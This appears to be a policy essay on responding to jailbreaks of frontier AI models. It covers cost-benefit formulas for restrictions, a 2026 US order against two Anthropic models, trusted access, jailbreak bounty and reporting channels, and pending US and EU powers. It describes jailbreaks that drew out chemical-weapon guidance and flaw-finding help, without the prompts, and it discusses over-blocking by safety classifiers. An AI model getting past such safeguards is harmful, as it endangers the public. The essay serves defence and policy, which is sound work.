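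The weight given to refusing harmful requests, relative to answering harmless ones, can decide which model ranks higher. In an invented example, Model A refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and answers 70 per cent of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 90 per cent and answers 95 per cent. In an average with equal weights, B wins by 92.5 to 84.5. If refusing harmful requests counts five times as much, A wins by 94.2 to 90.8. The two tie when it counts about 2.8 times as much. The right weight depends on how much harm results when a model answers a harmful request and how much benefit is lost when it refuses a harmless one. It should be much higher for pathogens than for hacking.

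The index is also a poor measure of the false positives that security professionals complain about. Its first version deliberately covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it leaves out the dual-use requests where refusing does the most harm. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This realistically reflects what an attacker would face, though a hosting company could offer a safer version of the same open-weight model by adding a classifier.

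### When a restriction pays

A restriction is worthwhile if the expected harm it averts is greater than the benefits it removes. In symbols, it pays when

H × (1 − s) > B,

where H is the extra expected harm the unrestricted model would cause each year, s is the share of that harm that would happen anyway because attackers switch to something else, and B is the yearly benefit that legitimate users lose. B should leave out whatever those users can replace with other tools.

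Suppose a jailbroken model adds $500 million a year of expected harm, with each would-be attacker contributing an equal share, and that restricting it would cost legitimate users $200 million. All the figures in the table are invented.

| What happens after the restriction | Harm averted | Benefits lost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker can switch to another model | $500 million | $200 million | Yes |
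| Four-fifths of attackers switch to an equal model | $100 million | $200 million | No |
| Four-fifths switch to a model that helps them half as much | $300 million | $200 million | Yes |
| Four-fifths switch to an equal model, and legitimate users replace half of what they lost | $100 million | $100 million | It breaks even |

With these numbers, the restriction is no longer worthwhile once more than 60 per cent of the harm would happen anyway. Rescorla thinks it impractical to stop skilled people from misusing AI, because they can turn to open models that are already good enough for many purposes. For skilled people, s is close to 1. It is lower for novices, who may not know how to set up an open-weight model, and for tasks that only the best closed models can do.

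The last row of the table, on switching to other models, is easy to forget. Opponents of a restriction often point out that attackers will switch, while supporters point out that defenders can. Both may be right, so whether the restriction is justified depends on who can switch more easily. Attackers probably have the advantage, since a criminal can download another model immediately, while a bank may need months to approve a new supplier and may prohibit Chinese models.

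### Rare catastrophes and unknown probabilities

The figures so far describe steady losses, such as those from cybercrime. A small chance of a far larger loss can easily outweigh them. In the second row of the table, the restriction's costs exceed its benefits by $100 million a year. It would break even if it also lowered the annual chance of a pandemic by one in 100,000, assuming the pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage (0.00001 × $10 trillion = $100 million).

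An assessor only has to judge whether such a small probability is above or below the break-even point, not estimate it exactly. When estimating the reduction in risk, the assessor also has to allow for attackers who would switch to an equally capable model.

Uncertainty about the probability usually strengthens the case for restriction. Suppose an assessor thinks the reduction could be one in a million, one in 100,000, one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, and considers each equally likely. The average is about one in 3,600, which is worth $2.8 billion a year. The most pessimistic value, one in 1,000, accounts for 90 per cent of that total. Using the middle of the range instead, around one in 30,000, would give about $300 million a year.

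This makes the calculation easy to abuse, because anyone who wants a restriction can add a possibility bad enough to dominate the result. Unlikely benefits can also be enormous. For example, a model might help someone develop a vaccine in time or find a flaw that would have brought down a power grid. An assessor who counts unlikely disasters but ignores these benefits will favour restriction nearly every time. The best defence is to require evidence for each end of the range, such as a laboratory trial or a record of past attempts, and to show how the verdict changes when the most extreme value is removed.

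### The open letter against the order

SC Media reported that soon after the June order, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026) quotes them complaining that the order had "taken the best models away from" defenders. They said that doing this without a good reason was dangerous when adversaries were advancing quickly.

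The signers knew what security teams needed, and the difference in how easily attackers and defenders can switch supports their argument. But the argument is more convincing for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. On launch day, an Anthropic executive told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might block some legitimate security work. Defenders who lost Fable 5 could still use Opus 4.8, which was already handling the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. Mythos 5's users lost a much more capable tool, but many got it back two weeks later.

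The letter is also in some tension with Anthropic's defence that other models could find the flaws in the Amazon report. If they could, defenders could use those models too, and losing Fable 5 made little difference to them for that kind of work. Conversely, if the government was right that Fable 5 could give attackers an exceptional capability, vetted defenders were losing one as well. Both sides should judge Fable 5's value to attackers and defenders against the same alternatives.

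Some of the order's drawbacks were unrelated to security. The congressional letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, raised questions about American competitiveness. Foreign customers who have seen a US model suddenly become unavailable have a new reason to choose one that no government can switch off, probably a Chinese open-weight model. The order could therefore have increased the use of models that the US government can't control.

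### Policy on open weights

US policy has mostly favoured open weights. In its 2024 report, NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks and not restrict open weights for the time being. One reason it gave was that no model of the time, open or closed, helped more with designing weapons than the internet did. This no longer holds. Two years later, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. NTIA had expected this might change, and its advice was explicitly about the models of 2024. The report is still useful as an account of the benefits of open weights, but it isn't evidence that today's open-weight models are safe.

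President Trump revoked the previous administration's safety and reporting rules in January 2025, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open-weight models. The June 2026 order was much more restrictive, but it applied to two closed models. Encouraging open-weight releases while restricting closed models is hard to defend on safety grounds alone, because developers can still monitor and repair closed models. The best justification is that closed models were more capable in June, so new dangers would appear in them first.

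Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers, who would release weights in tiers and only with credible evidence that they can keep the risks under control. They argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, and that anyone who waits for clear harm will be too late to recall the model. This argument is strong when a decision can't be reversed. But a developer can hardly show that a very capable model will stay safe against training methods nobody has invented yet, so the rule could amount to a ban on releasing the most capable models' weights. If only careful developers followed it, users who wanted open weights would get them from less careful ones.

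Rescorla draws nearly the opposite lesson and would focus on limiting the damage from misuse. This makes sense for fake images and routine hacking, where capable open models are already available, but less sense for a contagious pathogen, which could spread widely before anyone responded.

### Whether benefits can justify a catastrophic risk

Some people reject the calculation when the possible harm is a catastrophe. They don't think saving millions of people an hour each can compensate for a real chance of mass death. Those who die may never have used the model, and no later benefit can bring them back. The break-even formula doesn't account for either point, since it adds everyone's gains and losses together in dollars.

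Taken literally, the view would forbid universities and search engines, which also add slightly to the chance of a catastrophe and which almost nobody would close. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* is based on a more workable version, which sets a limit on the probability and allows ordinary trade-offs below it. Suppose the limit is one in 100,000 a year. A model that adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster causes $1 billion of expected harm. If it brings $5 billion of benefits, it passes the break-even test but is still ruled out because it exceeds the limit.

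The limit seems better for irreversible decisions that could cause a mass-casualty event, such as releasing the weights of a model with exceptional skill in biology. Under a limit, overestimating the benefits can't justify taking the risk. But someone still has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and a developer that would have exaggerated the benefits can understate the danger instead. The limit is also a poor guide for responding to a single jailbreak if attackers have access to an equally capable model, because withdrawing the jailbroken one would harm its users considerably and barely change the chance of a catastrophe.

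## Choosing a response to a jailbreak

Withdrawing a model is the most disruptive response a developer can make to a jailbreak, and few jailbreaks justify it. The table lists the main responses from mildest to strongest, ending with measures that protect the likely targets without changing the model. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Response | What it stops | Speed | Who bears the cost | When it fails |
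|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and watch | Repeated misuse by accounts the developer can identify | Immediate | Users, who lose some privacy | One answer is enough to do harm, or attackers keep opening new accounts |
| Patch the classifier | The reported technique and close variants | Days to weeks | Users whose harmless requests look similar | Attackers find a different technique |
| Widen the safety margin | Many techniques that rely on borderline requests | Hours to days | Everyone who works in that field | The jailbreak gets past the classifier altogether |
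| Route requests to a weaker model | Help that only the stronger model can give | Hours, if the routing already exists | Legitimate users who need the stronger model | The weaker model is good enough for the attack |
| Require identity checks or trusted access | Anonymous use of the most dangerous abilities | Weeks or months, unless a vetting scheme exists | People who can't prove who they are | Someone steals or misuses a vetted account |
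| Withdraw the model | All use through the developer's service | Hours | Every user | Attackers have an equally good model |
| Strengthen the likely targets | Attacks made with any model | Weeks to years | The targets' owners and taxpayers | Some targets never get the fix |

Logging can catch attackers that a classifier misses. An attacker and a defender may ask the same question about a software flaw, but their questions over a month will often differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a system in which, for this reason, a flagged request can trigger a review of the account's other conversations.

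Patches are narrow, but developers can sometimes make them quickly. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. In their August article for the newsletter AI Frontiers, Gleave and the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic needed no more than 18 days for its new Fable 5 classifier. Developers can also look for techniques that nobody has reported yet. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a high-end AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

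Widening the safety margin is usually faster than retraining a classifier, but it blocks far more harmless requests. OpenAI reduces this overblocking with a second check. When a classifier flags an answer, the system can pause while a larger model checks the conversation and either releases or blocks the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wide margin catches 10,000 harmless requests and 95 malicious ones a day, and that the larger model classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. About 500 harmless requests then stay blocked instead of 10,000, but about five malicious ones get through that the first check would have stopped. The second check also delays the answer for everyone whose request needs it.

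Routing a request to a weaker model withholds only the extra capability of the stronger one. Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 was negligible for the tasks in the Amazon report but would be large for exploiting the Firefox flaws.

### Trusted access

Trusted access is useful when an attacker and a defender would make the same request, because the developer judges the person instead of the request. Anthropic's three levels of vetted cyber access work this way, as does OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* describes as a limited preview for vetted security professionals and selected teams.

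An attacker who can't jailbreak the public model may try to get into a vetted account instead. The AI Track mentions that Anthropic was investigating reported unauthorised access to Mythos through a vendor's systems. This risk grows with the number of partners. Anthropic's Glasswing programme reached about 160 organisations before the June dispute. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of letting an outsider in (an invented figure), there would be about an 80 per cent chance that at least one did so in a given year (1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.8). Developers can limit the damage by giving each partner only the model abilities it needs for its work and by monitoring vetted accounts closely.

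Keeping the list short lowers this risk but leaves out many defenders. Large companies get access first, although a small hospital or water company may need the help more. Whoever chooses the partners also gains a lot of power over them and their competitors, which matters more once the government helps choose.

### Withdrawing the model and strengthening targets

A developer can withdraw part of a model's service. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill, lists partial measures, including slowing the service, disabling one capability and moving customers to an earlier version. These measures work only if the company has built the controls in advance. In June, Anthropic had not built controls based on users' nationality.

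Strengthening the targets is the one response that still works after attackers switch models, and one of the few available for open-weight models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the Treasury in charge of setting up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and prioritise fixes. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Trusted access favours big companies, and this would partly correct that. But finding more flaws won't help much while open-source maintainers are still struggling to fix the ones they already know about.

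### Getting a report to the people who can act

Amazon's chief executive could tell the White House about the Fable 5 jailbreak directly. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such access, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper describe how few other ways they have to report one.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay outsiders to report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Once the company accepts them, finders must sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit the jailbreak without seeing the marking criteria. The agreement may prevent them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which give them nowhere to describe the method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper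 emailed a universal jailbreak to the address that SpaceXAI, then called xAI, gives for such reports. The email included evidence that the jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, warn other developers and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Gleave and Barton-Cooper think Anthropic is more open about cyber because of the pressure it faced in June, not because the risks differ. That is plausible, but a leaked technique for getting weapons instructions could do more lasting harm than one for finding software flaws. This is a good reason to keep weapons jailbreaks somewhat more secret.

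When reporting channels are poor, a frustrated finder may post the jailbreak on social media or sell it. Companies also have a legal reason to ignore reports, since a record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them for negligence. Barton-Cooper, who finds jailbreaks, and Gleave, whose organisation tests models, would both benefit from better-paid and more open programmes, but most of the gaps they describe are easy to confirm from the companies' published rules.

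One proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would take reports all year, score them against a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant officials at the same time. The person who found a flaw could publish it after developers had a limited time to fix it. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software flaws, has worked in a similar way since 1988. In July, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, though developers can still choose not to respond.

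CNAS would instead give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which would also share the results across government and decide when anyone could publish. They would meet developers monthly to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. These agencies know more about real attackers than a private body could. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it has a reason to keep a useful jailbreak secret, and foreign researchers may not want to report to it. It would be better for an independent body to receive the reports and for CAISI to be its contact in government. A report could then travel like this:

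1. The finder stops testing once the bypass is proven, keeps the prompts private, and tells the developer and the clearinghouse together.
2. The developer acknowledges the report within a day and searches its logs for anyone else using the technique.
3. Independent testers reproduce the jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and warn any that are affected.
4. If it is severe, CAISI immediately gets the full evidence and alerts the agencies that protect likely targets.
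5. After a fix, or after a few months without one, the finder publishes a general account that leaves out the working prompts.

Part of this already happens voluntarily. In June, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

### What governments can do now

The June executive order mainly covers the period before release. Developers can choose to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to select those partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber capability. That test would apparently miss a model that was dangerous only in biology. The order contains no procedure for handling jailbreaks reported after release.

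The same section of the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Commerce used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This didn't violate the text of the order, which limits only what that section authorises, but it made the voluntary scheme look much less voluntary. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but didn't release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

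OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test of this approach. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to limit the launch to government-approved partners, and called this the first such request before a release. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But in a staff memo quoted by Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said the government was approving access "customer by customer", which suggests much closer control.

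The limits lasted 13 days, until OpenAI released the model broadly, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported on 9 July. No publicly reported jailbreak prompted the limits, and OpenAI had rated the model below its Critical cyber threshold. The company said it had agreed to them because accepting them was the best path to a wide release, but that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default". OpenAI had an obvious reason to agree, given what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

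Since 2 August, the European Commission has had clearer powers to demand information from a company, get access to its model for evaluation, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Under the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can ask a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the EU. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For open-weight models, this power is useful mainly before release.

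Britain tests models through its AI Security Institute but has no equivalent power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists a "power to stop" and a legal right of access to models among the gaps in UK law.

Two pending U.S. bills would create such powers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewals would require new findings. An order could cover particular users or uses, or apply only while a specified safeguard is missing, so Commerce could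 require a narrow fix without shutting the model down.

The bill's definition also affects the choice of baseline, because it excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Showing that rival models give the same answer, which was Anthropic's main defence in June, wouldn't meet that exclusion. A developer might still argue that help from freely available models is "publicly available", a phrase used elsewhere in the definition, so Congress should clarify which baseline it means.

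The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, after certain incidents. A jailbreak that attackers used might qualify if the model's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage, but one that researchers found in testing wouldn't. The bill could therefore limit further harm after a disaster, but it wouldn't help with most jailbreak reports. It also covers only companies that offer access to a model through a service, so it wouldn't apply to a developer that only publishes weights.

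Members introduced both bills in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. LegiScan's bill-tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as still in committee. Both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, though members could reintroduce them. The law firm WilmerHale's note *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight in the coming year.

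### One-off orders or a statutory process

Speed is the best argument for one-off orders. Commerce acted about a day after Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary. But the FRONTIER Act would allow the same speed, because the Secretary could skip advance notice in an emergency and a provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The EU process is slower because it requires an evaluation before a demand to reduce a systemic risk.

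One-off orders also tend to be secret. The public learned the legal grounds for the June export controls only because Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Some secrecy is justified, since details of a jailbreak could help attackers, but that's no reason to hide who makes the decision, what standard they apply or how a company can appeal. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would publish final orders with redactions. It would send provisional ones to Congress within three days but wouldn't have to publish them.

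Secrecy also makes the process less fair. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that have read the White House framework are the big ones, while open-source developers were mostly left out. Conner also wrote Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which warns that a president could secretly favour a political ally or a company in which he had invested. The think tank criticises this administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models.

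Either statute would give companies formal rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that companies in the EU get the procedural rights of an earlier regulation on product checks. That regulation normally gives them at least ten working days to respond before authorities act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could get a hearing at which Commerce had to justify its order, but no court could review the evidence for a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A company could therefore lose its main product for 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June controls lasted, without a court reviewing the evidence.

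The June letter's legal grounds didn't depend on how serious the jailbreak was. The FRONTIER Act would require a written factual basis for every final order, so officials would have had to explain why they thought Fable 5 could contribute to a disaster. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside assessors, who must alert Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for one, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any. The EU bases its demands on evaluations but may lack the people to do them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030.

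The FRONTIER Act would be a clear improvement on another private letter, particularly if Congress made the technical assessment compulsory and let courts step in sooner. The Act also has a loophole to close. It would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials gave other reasons in the June letter, so they could try export law again.

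### Deciding what to do about a report

An assessor can work through a reported jailbreak in five steps:

1. Reproduce it, then put the same requests to the model without the jailbreak and to the best alternative an attacker could use.
2. If the jailbreak adds something, find out how many tasks it works on, whether it lasts through long ones, and who already has it.
3. Test which responses actually stop it.
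4. Start with the mildest response that works, and move to a stronger one only if the extra harm it averts exceeds the extra cost to legitimate users. If the harm could be an irreversible catastrophe, first rule out any response that leaves the risk above an agreed limit.
5. Give every restriction an end date and a condition for lifting it, and reassess when a comparable open-weight model appears.

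Suppose a researcher privately reports that a reworded request gets a closed model to find a common type of flaw in websites. Two public models do the same without a jailbreak, and the developer finds no sign of an attack in its logs. The jailbreak belongs at the lowest severity level because it gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get. A patch that blocked 3,000 harmless coding requests a day, at $5 each, would cost $15,000 a day and prevent almost no harm. The developer should thank the researcher, keep watching the logs, and add the example to the next round of training if that doesn't increase false positives.

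Suppose someone posts a universal jailbreak on a public forum. It gets a closed model to answer nearly every dangerous biology question, no other available model gives comparable help, and 400 accounts use it within six hours. The developer should suspend those accounts for review, alert CAISI and other developers, and test whether blocking all biology requests from unvetted users would stop the jailbreak. A proper fix will take ten days, during which the jailbreak adds a one-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is therefore $100 million. Blocking biology would cost legitimate users $5 million, and withdrawing the whole model would cost them $50 million.

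If the biology block removes 90 per cent of the risk, it averts $90 million of harm for $5 million. Withdrawing the model as well would avert only another $10 million and cost an extra $45 million, so the block is the better choice unless the remaining one-in-a-million chance is above the agreed limit. If the jailbreak gets past the block so often that the block removes only 20 per cent of the risk, withdrawal would avert another $80 million for the same $45 million, so the developer should take the model offline until the fix is ready.
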